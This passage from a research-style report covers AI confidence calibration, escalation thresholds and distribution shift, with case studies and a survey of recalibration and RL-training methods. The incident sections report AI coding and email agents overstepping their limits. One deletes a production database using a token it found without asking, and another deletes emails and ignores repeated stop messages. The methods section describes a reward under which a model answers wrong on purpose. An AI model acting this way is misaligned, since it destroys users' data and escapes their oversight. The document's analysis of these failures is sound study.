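Exponent traced the second movement to a mistake about where the woman was. Just before impact, only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, was in view of the car's lidar, the laser sensors that its collision software used to locate objects. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one. After a frontal impact the car would have made an emergency stop, but after a side impact its rules required it to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map led the software to reject the position as a stopping place.

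Other sensor data contradicted the side-impact label. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without identifying what they were. Her body resisted the car's motion enough to make a front wheel spin, and the mismatch between the wheels finally triggered a fault mode that stopped the car. This mechanical check limited the harm, but the software never recognised that a person was under the car.

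The car contacted people but did not wait for them. Within seconds it sent a short video to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona, and staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car should have needed an override from the remote staff before moving again. It was stationary and had no passengers, so waiting would mainly have blocked a lane. Moving with a person underneath was far worse, so even a small chance that someone was there would have justified the wait.

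Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid the first impact even if its software had reacted to the other driver's collision. Koopman, using figures from Exponent's analysis, writes instead that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as the woman entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. They agree about what happened next. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

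According to Quinn Emanuel, this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles of driving. One injury is too few to estimate the underlying risk precisely. If such injuries happen at a constant rate per mile, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one injury per 1.4 million miles to one per 200 million.

Regulators treated the second movement as more than an isolated accident. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, was already investigating whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. On 7 November, Cruise recalled its software for a defect that could make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permit two weeks earlier, saying the company had not told it about the dragging.

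Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video at its meetings with officials, but that connection problems had probably kept several officials from seeing it clearly. It also concluded that Cruise staff had not pointed out the dragging. It did not find that the staff had meant to mislead anyone, but it had interviewed only people who worked for Cruise. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

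The report also shows that information can travel slowly after a handover. According to notes from an internal review, one remote assistant saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet, and another saw the car already pulling over. The first company-wide message that the car had dragged her came at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash.

### A sepsis warning that often did not appear

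A warning system can fail at a new site without anyone noticing, because nobody sees the alerts it fails to send. Epic, a US maker of electronic health records, supplies hospitals with a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals can set the system to alert staff when a score passes a threshold.

Epic's documentation reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 in which the patient had sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check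 about eight patients to find one case.

No other threshold could have fixed both problems, because the model ranked patients too poorly.

The model had not been developed on data from this hospital or its patients. Epic had also defined sepsis using billing codes when it developed the model, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. Some of the gap may therefore come from measuring a different outcome rather than from a change in the patients.

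The model had no way to indicate that it could not assess a patient, so it could give the same low score to a patient who was well and to a sick one whose signs it could not interpret. Doctors and nurses were still watching the patients, and in many cases they caught sepsis before the model did. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, or 7% of the total, who had not received antibiotics in time.

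This is the only example with failure rates, because the study covered every stay, including those without an alert. Incident reports would have included few of the missed cases, since nobody would have had a reason to blame the model for them.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. Cursor made the agent software, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, and Railway hosted the database. Some press reports confused these roles. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, for example, describes Cursor as Railway's product.

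The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and searched for an access token that would let it do so. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. A single command then deleted the production volume and the backups stored in it, and the whole operation took nine seconds.

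In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the main events. He adds that Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same kind of deletion, while the interface the agent used carried it out immediately. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers, whereas Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Both writers had a stake in who was blamed, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was promoting its own tools for AI agents.

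It is unclear what was new for the agent. The task was routine, and mismatched credentials are a common obstacle. The token was the most unusual part, because it had much wider permissions than its purpose suggested, which had surprised Crane too. The case is therefore only weak evidence about distribution shift.

The evidence of overconfidence is also weaker than it first appears. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and should have asked first. Crane calls this a confession, but the model wrote it after being asked to explain a disaster, and it does not record any probability the model assigned before acting. The agent's actions are better evidence, because it deleted a volume without asking even though Crane says the project's settings included explicit safety rules.

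Good calibration might not have prevented this, because the fault may have been a threshold for asking that ignored the stakes. Even an agent that was rightly 99% confident that the volume held only test data should have asked if losing the production database was more than 100 times as bad as interrupting someone.

The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the volume was already gone, and PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor with AI-generated text, lists significant data loss but does not mention the recovery in its summary, so a researcher who counted harms from such entries would overstate this one.

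Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent used. Like other limits on what an agent may do, the delay works whether or not the agent is uncertain.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails in a failure that looks similar but seems to have had a different cause. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected the agent to an email inbox. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until Yue approved. The agent started deleting emails anyway.

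Yue had tested this procedure for weeks on a small inbox, where it worked, but the real inbox was much larger. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session exceeds that limit, the agent software replaces earlier material with a shorter version, which developers call compaction. According to Yue, compaction removed the instruction to wait.

If that is right, better calibration would not have helped, because the agent was no longer working under the instruction that told it when to ask for approval. That instruction required approval for every deletion, no matter how confident the agent was or how well calibrated its confidence.

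The test inbox, unlike the real one, was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of successful tests did not show whether the agent would retain the instruction afterwards. A check for unfamiliar emails might have missed this difference, because both inboxes contained the same kind of material. In Goldman (2026), Yue calls relying on this workflow a "rookie mistake".

Unlike Crane, Yue noticed the deletions while they were under way and had time to react. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue sent four messages, first asking what the agent was doing and then telling it to stop. The messages had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer that hosted the agent. The lost instruction does not explain why the messages to stop failed, because Yue sent them after that instruction had disappeared.

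Nearly all the public evidence comes from Yue's posts and screenshots, and the extent of the damage is unclear. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) refers only to an attempt to delete emails, and a screenshot shows that one of the agent's commands exempted messages on a list to keep.

### When every car asks at once

During the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis asked for help more often than remote staff could promptly answer. A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to about 30% of the city and turned off its traffic signals. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in confirmation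 requests, which created a backlog that delayed answers and added to the congestion.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, summarised the effects of the blackout after a public hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews moved at least two of them. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo, which once took almost an hour to respond.

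Each car's request may have been reasonable by itself. Waymo introduced the confirmation rule during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and says the rule worked during smaller outages. The rule failed when one event caused a large part of the fleet to request confirmation for the same reason.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4,000 cars each ask for help once every 20 hours on a normal day, which makes 200 requests an hour. Staff can answer 1,200 an hour, six times the usual demand. If the requests were independent, even an hour with 300 of them would be extremely rare. Then a blackout makes each car ask once every two hours, so 2,000 requests arrive each hour and the queue grows by 800 an hour. After two hours, 1,600 cars are waiting, and the last in line will get an answer in 80 minutes. If demand then returns to 200 requests an hour, clearing the backlog takes 96 minutes.

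A stalled robotaxi stops sending new requests for help, but it can also block other cars. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were trapped behind others, so staff may need to free particular cars first instead of answering requests in the order they arrive. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had suggested, explicitly as speculation, that the requests might have exceeded the staff's capacity. Smith also listed a loss of wireless communication and cars rejecting the advice they received as possible causes.

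The simplest rule for when to ask for help assigns a fixed penalty to each request, but a car that stops in a traffic lane does more harm the longer it stays there. Smith writes that a system that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as a lower level of automation than one that keeps moving safely or finds a safe place to stop. By that standard, asking for help is a safe response to doubt only if the car can also wait safely.

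Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park. It then began updating the whole fleet with information about regional outages so that the cars can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This information may justify more confidence in treating a dark intersection as a four-way stop, because an outage explains the dark signal. Alternatively, Waymo could have lowered the confidence a car needs to proceed without help, which also shortens the queue but allows more errors. Under the models of congested experts in the previous section, this threshold should be lower when many cases are waiting.

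The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could handle many dark signals, but they don't show which change was needed. Judging whether the cars asked for help too often would require knowing how many requests they made and how often the staff's answer changed what a car did.

At the hearing, Waymo said it had also given its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a system for prioritizing the most urgent problems. The company declined to say how many remote staff it has per car or when it would have more capacity, so city officials could not work out how large a surge it could handle in the next blackout.

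## Can confidence be repaired with little or no data from the new conditions?

An operator can often correct an agent's confidence for new conditions with a few hundred labelled cases (cases with known right answers). Without labels, any correction has to assume something about how the old and new conditions are related, and unlabelled data may not show whether that assumption is true.

### A few labelled cases

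The simplest repair is to refit the temperature on labelled cases from the new conditions. A temperature fitted on old data often fails after a shift, but new labels show how often the model is right now. How precisely they show it depends on their number. If the true accuracy is 70%, the 95% margin of error from n randomly chosen cases is about

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n).

| Labelled cases | Margin of error |
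|---|---|
| 50 | 13 points |
| 100 | 9 points |
| 500 | 4 points |
| 2,000 | 2 points |

Fifty labels are enough to show that a model reporting 95% confidence is badly overconfident, but not to reliably distinguish 65% accuracy from 75%.

Choosing an escalation threshold takes more labels, because only the cases above the threshold show how often the agent is right when it acts alone. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, calculates that an operator who wants to be 95% sure of at least 95% accuracy on those cases needs at least 58 of them, all answered correctly. For 99% accuracy, the operator needs 298, again all correct. If only a fifth of cases are above the threshold, the operator has to label about 290 cases to get 58. So many are needed because an agent with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would still get 58 cases in a row right about 5% of the time.

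Picking the lowest threshold at which the measured accuracy reaches the target leaves the true accuracy close to the target, but below it about half the time. In Brom's tests, this rule missed the target too often in 147 of 190 evaluations, even though the labelled cases and the test cases came from the same distribution.

Even a small shift can make an old threshold unsafe. Brom set a threshold for Jev, a commercial model, using English requests to a voice assistant and a target of 95% accuracy on the requests Jev handled alone. The threshold reliably met the target in only 8 of 51 other languages. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) never rose above 0.030, but its English accuracy had been only 1.2 points above the target, so losing that much accuracy in another language was enough to miss it.

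New labels helped another model, Laya, meet the target in more languages, but reduced how many requests it could handle alone. With the English threshold, Laya reliably met the target in one of the 51 language versions. With 1,000 labelled cases in each language and a cautious rule for choosing the threshold, it reliably met the target in 35, but typically handled only 45 of every 1,000 requests itself.

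Brom also tested four new subjects, including news headlines and political claims. After fine-tuning and a new temperature for each subject, Laya had an ECE of 0.006 to 0.048, while Jev's uncorrected scores had an ECE of 0.076 to 0.171. Refitting the temperature would not have worked for Jev, because its interface rounds the scores and returns about three quarters of them as exactly 1.00.

Good calibration did not make either model useful on the political claims, which had six possible ratings. The fine-tuned versions of Laya were right on only 60% to 65% of even the 20 claims they were most confident about. An agent that needed 90% accuracy would have to ask for help with every claim.

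Some methods use scored examples without refitting anything. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a language model states its confidence on practice questions and receives scores. Later prompts then include a summary of its past over- or underconfidence. This reduced average ECE by 58% across four models and three benchmarks.

### Unlabelled inputs from the new conditions

Unlabelled inputs are usually much easier to collect than labelled ones. Suppose 90% of a household robot's labelled photographs show daytime scenes and 10% show night scenes, but its new owner uses it equally by day and by night. When the robot reports 90% confidence, it is right on 95% of daytime scenes and 65% of night scenes. Its accuracy at that confidence was 92% on the old photographs but will be 80% in the new home.

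Importance weighting can find the 80% without labels from the new home. It gives each old case the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where q(x) is how common such an input is in the new data and p(x) how common it was in the old. Each daytime photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each night photograph 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted accuracy of the old cases is 80%, and the operator can fit a temperature to the weighted cases as usual.

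*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves that the weighted calibration loss on old data equals the loss on new data under pure covariate shift, where the inputs change but the same input still has the same chance of each answer. If a bank tightens its lending policy while the applications stay the same, the chance of approval changes but every weight is 1, so the method corrects nothing.

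The weights are also unknown in practice. A common way to estimate them is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it trains on equal numbers of each and gives an image an 80% chance of being new, that image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. These weights are accurate only if the second classifier is well calibrated.

*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) adds the usual assumption that anything common in the new data also had a reasonable chance of appearing in the old data. Large weights make the estimate depend on very few cases. A standard formula, (Σw)² / Σw², gives the equivalent number of equally weighted cases. For 1,000 old photographs, that number is about 360 if 100 are night scenes and about 40 if only 10 are. If the old data contain no night scenes, no weighting can show how the robot performs at night.

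Label shift, where only the class frequencies change, calls for a different correction. Take the pneumonia classifier from the first section, calibrated where half the patients were ill. Suppose it flagged 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones there, and flags 18% of all patients in the new clinic. If π is the share of patients who are ill, then

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.18,

so π is 10%. At that rate, as the earlier example showed, the operator should correct a reported 90% to 50%.

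This correction can do harm if its assumption is false. For example, half the patients in the new clinic might still be ill, but a different scanner might make pneumonia harder to see, so that the classifier flags only 18% of patients. The correction would still produce an estimate that 10% are ill and lower the classifier's estimate for every patient, although the classifier is already missing most of the pneumonia.

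*A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) notes that practitioners typically assume either covariate shift or label shift. The choice matters because the same unlabelled X-rays can fit both assumptions. If an image had a 90% chance of showing pneumonia before the shift, it still has that chance in the new clinic under covariate shift, but a 50% chance under label shift. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) says the problem is underspecified without some assumption about how the two distributions are related. Knowing the clinic or having a few dozen labels would help an operator choose.

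### Imitating the shift

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, create their own shifted data by corrupting labelled images at several strengths, and fit a temperature to each version. For a set of new images, they use the temperature from the version on which the model's average confidence is closest to its average confidence on the new set.

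The corruption can be of a different kind from the real shift. In one example, the new images were warped and the labelled copies were pixelated at six levels. The copies whose average confidence was closest to that of the new images also gave the lowest calibration error. The paper reports that a simpler variant, which fits one temperature to all the corrupted copies together, works about as well.

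The method of Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, fits two corrections. One uses ordinary labelled data, and the other uses a selection from the same data with ten wrong answers for every right one. The weight on the ordinary correction is

α = average confidence on new data / average confidence on old data.

Suppose average confidence falls from 80% to 60%, so α is 0.75. If the ordinary correction multiplies the raw scores by 0.8 and the hard one by 0.2, the blend multiplies them by 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. With two classes, a gap of 4 between the raw scores then gives 93% confidence, compared with 96% under the ordinary correction alone. On familiar data α stays near 1, so the blend stays close to the ordinary correction. This avoids a problem Zou and colleagues found with corrections fitted only to altered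 images, which can make calibration on familiar data much worse.

Both methods use the model's average confidence to estimate how far conditions have changed, so they fail if accuracy drops but confidence doesn't. In the satellite tests by Lehmann and colleagues, cloud reduced accuracy much more than confidence. Salvador and colleagues' method would probably match such images with mildly corrupted copies on which the model is still fairly accurate, and so correct too little. If average confidence did not drop at all, α would be 1 and the blend would apply only the ordinary correction.

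### Labelled data from a different unfamiliar domain

A developer with no data from the conditions an agent will face may still have labelled data from some other source unfamiliar to the agent. Kamath and colleagues showed in 2020 that such data can help a model decide which questions to answer. Their test, described earlier, mixed 4,000 questions from SQuAD, the Wikipedia dataset they had trained the model on, with 4,000 from one of several other datasets, which included news stories, trivia and questions that require combining several facts. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but only 18% to 48% of the questions in each of the other datasets.

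The second classifier, called a calibrator, predicted whether each answer was right from the five highest softmax probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one unfamiliar dataset, and the test used a different unfamiliar dataset. The table shows the share of questions the system could answer at a given accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairs of datasets.

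| How the system chose which questions to answer | At 80% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48% | 21% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 54% | 27% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another unfamiliar dataset | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect selection | 75% | 67% |

Most of the improvement came from using a calibrator at all, since training it with the unfamiliar data added only about 2 points. Those data were more useful for training the calibrator than for training the question-answering model itself. When the model was trained on them, the system could answer 52% of questions at 80% accuracy using softmax confidence. Averaging over 30 runs with dropout reached 57% without a calibrator, but took 30 times as much computation.

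The choice of unfamiliar data also mattered. Training the calibrator on one of the two datasets with passages from web searches improved its results on the other, but training on any other dataset helped little with questions that required combining facts. When all the test questions came from one source, the calibrator was hardly better than softmax confidence. When Kamath and colleagues had labelled examples from the target dataset, retraining the question-answering model worked better than training a calibrator. Their advice therefore applies to a developer who expects a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions but can't obtain the unfamiliar ones in advance.

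In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) combined labelled data from many subjects with a small unlabelled sample from the new one. They created 20,000 mixtures of subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history, and trained a model to read 20 questions from a mixture and predict how accurate another model would be above each confidence level. For PaLM 2 Large, a confidence threshold chosen from these predictions reached the 90% accuracy target on 85% of new mixtures, compared with 64% for a threshold based on all subjects together. The method requires labelled data from subjects that resemble the new one.

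### Language models that supply their own labels

Several methods from 2026 use a language model's own outputs in place of labels. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) retrains a model on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. The model answers each question 32 times. Training rewards it for giving the most common answer and for stating a confidence equal to the share of samples that agree with that answer, so an answer that appears 24 times should get 75%.

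Earlier training had calibrated a version of Qwen3-8B on mathematics. On a set of factual questions, the method reduced this model's ECE from 0.730 to 0.290 and raised its AUROC from 0.658 to 0.863. The model still answered only 15% of the questions correctly and remained poorly calibrated, but its confidence became much more useful for deciding which questions to hand over.

The method assumes that answers the model gives more often are more likely to be right. If a model repeats a misconception in 30 of 32 samples, it learns to state 94% confidence in that error. The training can also reinforce itself, because rewarding agreement makes the answers agree more, which raises the confidence targets. To limit this, the method takes its targets from a slowly updated record of earlier answers.

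Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) tested a second approach in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*. They asked the original model whether its answer was true, compared the result with the same check on alternative answers, and trained the model's stated confidence towards this estimate. This reduced ECE by 56% to 78% in four small models. For Llama 3.2-3B, it fell from 0.170 to 0.050. Agreement among ten samples was a poor target, and using it instead raised ECE to 0.432.

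The two papers used different models, questions and training procedures, so they don't show which target is better in general. They do show that an operator needs some evidence that a target tracks correctness before using it. For another small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, the self-check was no better than the stated confidence, so the method of Hedna and colleagues had no useful target to train the model on.

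Their method also made confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones in three of the four models. Phi 3.5-Mini's AUROC fell from 0.600 to 0.521, close to chance, while its ECE improved from 0.251 to 0.110.

Training a model to follow instructions and suit people's preferences often makes it overconfident. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures confidence with the base model, the version that exists before this training. It passes the finished model's answer through the base model and takes the average probability the base model assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence. For Llama 3.1-8B, this reduced the ECE on trivia questions from 0.173 to 0.031.

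Temperature scaling with labels usually worked better than the base model's score, with a lower ECE in 11 of 12 comparisons across three models and four sets of free-form questions. On SQuAD questions, for example, Llama's ECE was 0.091 with labels and 0.296 with the base model's score. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) also corrects one model using another, but requires the second model to be roughly calibrated. It suggests using a small labelled set to choose that model when prior knowledge is lacking.

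Recalibrating without labels can work nearly as well as recalibrating with them when the model changes but the questions do not. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, repeatedly trained a small model on its own answers, then chose a temperature that matched the average spread of its probabilities to that of the calibrated starting model. When the model was trained with focal loss, ECE was 0.147 with the old temperature, 0.094 with the new one and 0.091 with a temperature fitted on labels. But accuracy had hardly changed, so the original spread was still appropriate. On harder questions, restoring that spread would make the model as confident as it had been on the easier ones.

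### Noticing that conditions have changed

These methods help only if something prompts the operator or the agent to use them. The system by Hedna and colleagues monitors the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities, and starts retraining when entropy rises enough. This requires no labels, but it can't detect a change that leaves the model's outputs as they were, such as new inputs with familiar features or a change in which answers are correct.

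Checking a sample of results can reveal such changes, but slowly. Suppose an agent handles 500 cases a week on its own and a person checks 25 of them. If the agent's accuracy falls from 96% to 90%, the expected number of errors in the sample rises from 1 to 2.5. An alarm triggered by three or more errors in a weekly sample would miss the drop in more than half of the weeks after it happened. Before the drop, the same alarm would go off falsely in about one week in 13.

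Brom tested this kind of monitoring on streams of 9,000 requests, with people checking 5% of the cases the model handled alone. One system retrained the model when these checks gave strong evidence that accuracy had fallen below 95%. The first retraining typically came 1,924 requests after new kinds of request appeared, and 2,792 requests after some of the correct labels were swapped. The model acted alone on many requests in the meantime.

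Some harmful changes are too small to show up in overall accuracy. When Brom added typing errors to news headlines, Jev's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. Yet a threshold chosen on clean headlines to give 90% accuracy missed that target in half of the tests.

An operator can also choose a new threshold at regular intervals without waiting for an alarm. In Brom's streams, doing this every 500 requests reduced the share of periods below the accuracy target from 94% to 37% after new kinds of request appeared, and from 96% to 21% after the labels were swapped. People had to label 30% of all requests in the first case and 57% in the second.

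## Does training a language model for calibration carry over to new domains?

Training a language model for calibration usually makes it better calibrated in new domains than ordinary training does, but still worse than in the domain it was trained on. In most experiments from 2025 and 2026, the expected calibration error (ECE) on unfamiliar questions was between 0.15 and 0.35. Unlike most of the corrections in the previous section, which adjust a finished model's confidence, these methods change how the model is trained. They mainly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

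### Why rewarding only correct answers inflates confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 25% chance of guessing right receives an average reward of 0.25 if it guesses and 0 if it says it doesn't know, so it learns to guess. Its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so this training doesn't correct overconfidence.

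This training also makes each rewarded answer more probable, which raises confidence scores based on token probabilities. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model's accuracy improved.

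Three other studies measured the ECE of stated confidence before and after correctness-only training: *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026).

| Study | Model and training subject | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, after |
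|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, factual questions | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Calibration improved on familiar questions and worsened on unfamiliar ones. In the first row, the model was overconfident almost throughout, so its ECE plus its accuracy approximates its average confidence, which rose from about 93% to 100% on both kinds of question. Accuracy on familiar questions rose by more, from 40% to 63%, so the model became less overconfident on them. Accuracy on unfamiliar questions stayed near 54%, so it became more overconfident on those. Its AUROC was 0.50 on both because it gave nearly every answer the same confidence.

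Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains a model to reproduce given answers, usually with a loss equal to −log of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If "unsafe" is the correct label for 70% of similar messages, the model minimises this loss by giving "unsafe" a probability of 70%.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on three Qwen3 models, using the probability of the answer token as the confidence. They trained the models either to answer 500 commonsense questions or to classify 500 messages as safe or unsafe, then tested them on a different dataset for the same task. On the new commonsense questions, average ECE was 0.12 before training, 0.05 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.08 after reinforcement learning. On the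 new messages, the corresponding figures were 0.19, 0.09 and 0.15. Reinforcement learning left much of the overconfidence in place here but did not add to it, perhaps because the new datasets were similar to the training datasets and accuracy improved on them too.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the models trained by reinforcement learning reasoned before answering, while the fine-tuned ones answered immediately. Written reasoning can inflate the answer token's probability. When Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning for a different answer, the model switched to that answer at least 92% of the time and still assigned the new answer a probability close to 1.

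### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q after each answer. The reward is

z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence costs only 0.01.

If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

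p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]
= p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The second property depends on the size of the penalty. If the squared gap counts double, the best expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. A model can then do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, observed this behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B. On the hardest questions in one dataset, its accuracy was 21% with correctness-only training, 20% with the RLCR reward and 10% with the doubled penalty. On a set of hard maths problems,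 the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero.

Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently, though under all of them a model does best by stating the true probability. Models trained with a heavier penalty for overconfidence tended to be less overconfident. Such a reward might suit an agent for which making an error is much worse than asking for help. But the main tests used held-out questions from the training datasets, so they do not show whether the extra caution carries over to new subjects.

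### How far RLCR transfers

Damani and colleagues trained one set of models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions to vary how much evidence was missing. They then tested these models on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, commonsense, science and two levels of mathematics. They trained another set of models on mathematics, for which the unfamiliar datasets were HotpotQA and the four non-mathematical ones. The classifier in the table is a second language model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

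| Training subject and method | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only plus classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, correctness only plus classifier | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
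| Mathematics, RLCR | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

RLCR roughly halved the ECE on unfamiliar questions compared with correctness-only training, with little or no loss of accuracy. After RLCR training on HotpotQA, the model ranked right answers above wrong ones almost as well on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, but its ECE was seven times as high on the unfamiliar ones.

The average also combines errors in opposite directions. On SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, the HotpotQA-trained model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, which at that accuracy must come mostly from underconfidence. These figures imply that its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, so confidence differed by only 15 points while accuracy differed by 79. An agent that asks for help when its confidence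 is below 0.8 would ask about many CommonsenseQA questions that it could safely answer itself. The model was right 44% of the time on questions like those in its training, so its confidence may have stayed partly tied to that success rate, as the confidence of some probes did.

The proof does not rule this out. It shows which stated confidence maximizes the reward on a given question, but training adjusts the model only on the questions in the training set. A model could earn the maximum reward there by using a cue that new questions lack. For example, it might lower its confidence when the supplied paragraphs don't mention the subject of the question, which is no help on a trivia question that comes without paragraphs. Finding out whether the model has learned something more general requires testing it.

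Damani and colleagues tested whether the transfer occurs because the model writes an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a number. Without this analysis, RLCR's ECE on unfamiliar questions rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to write one reduced its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

### Do later methods transfer better?

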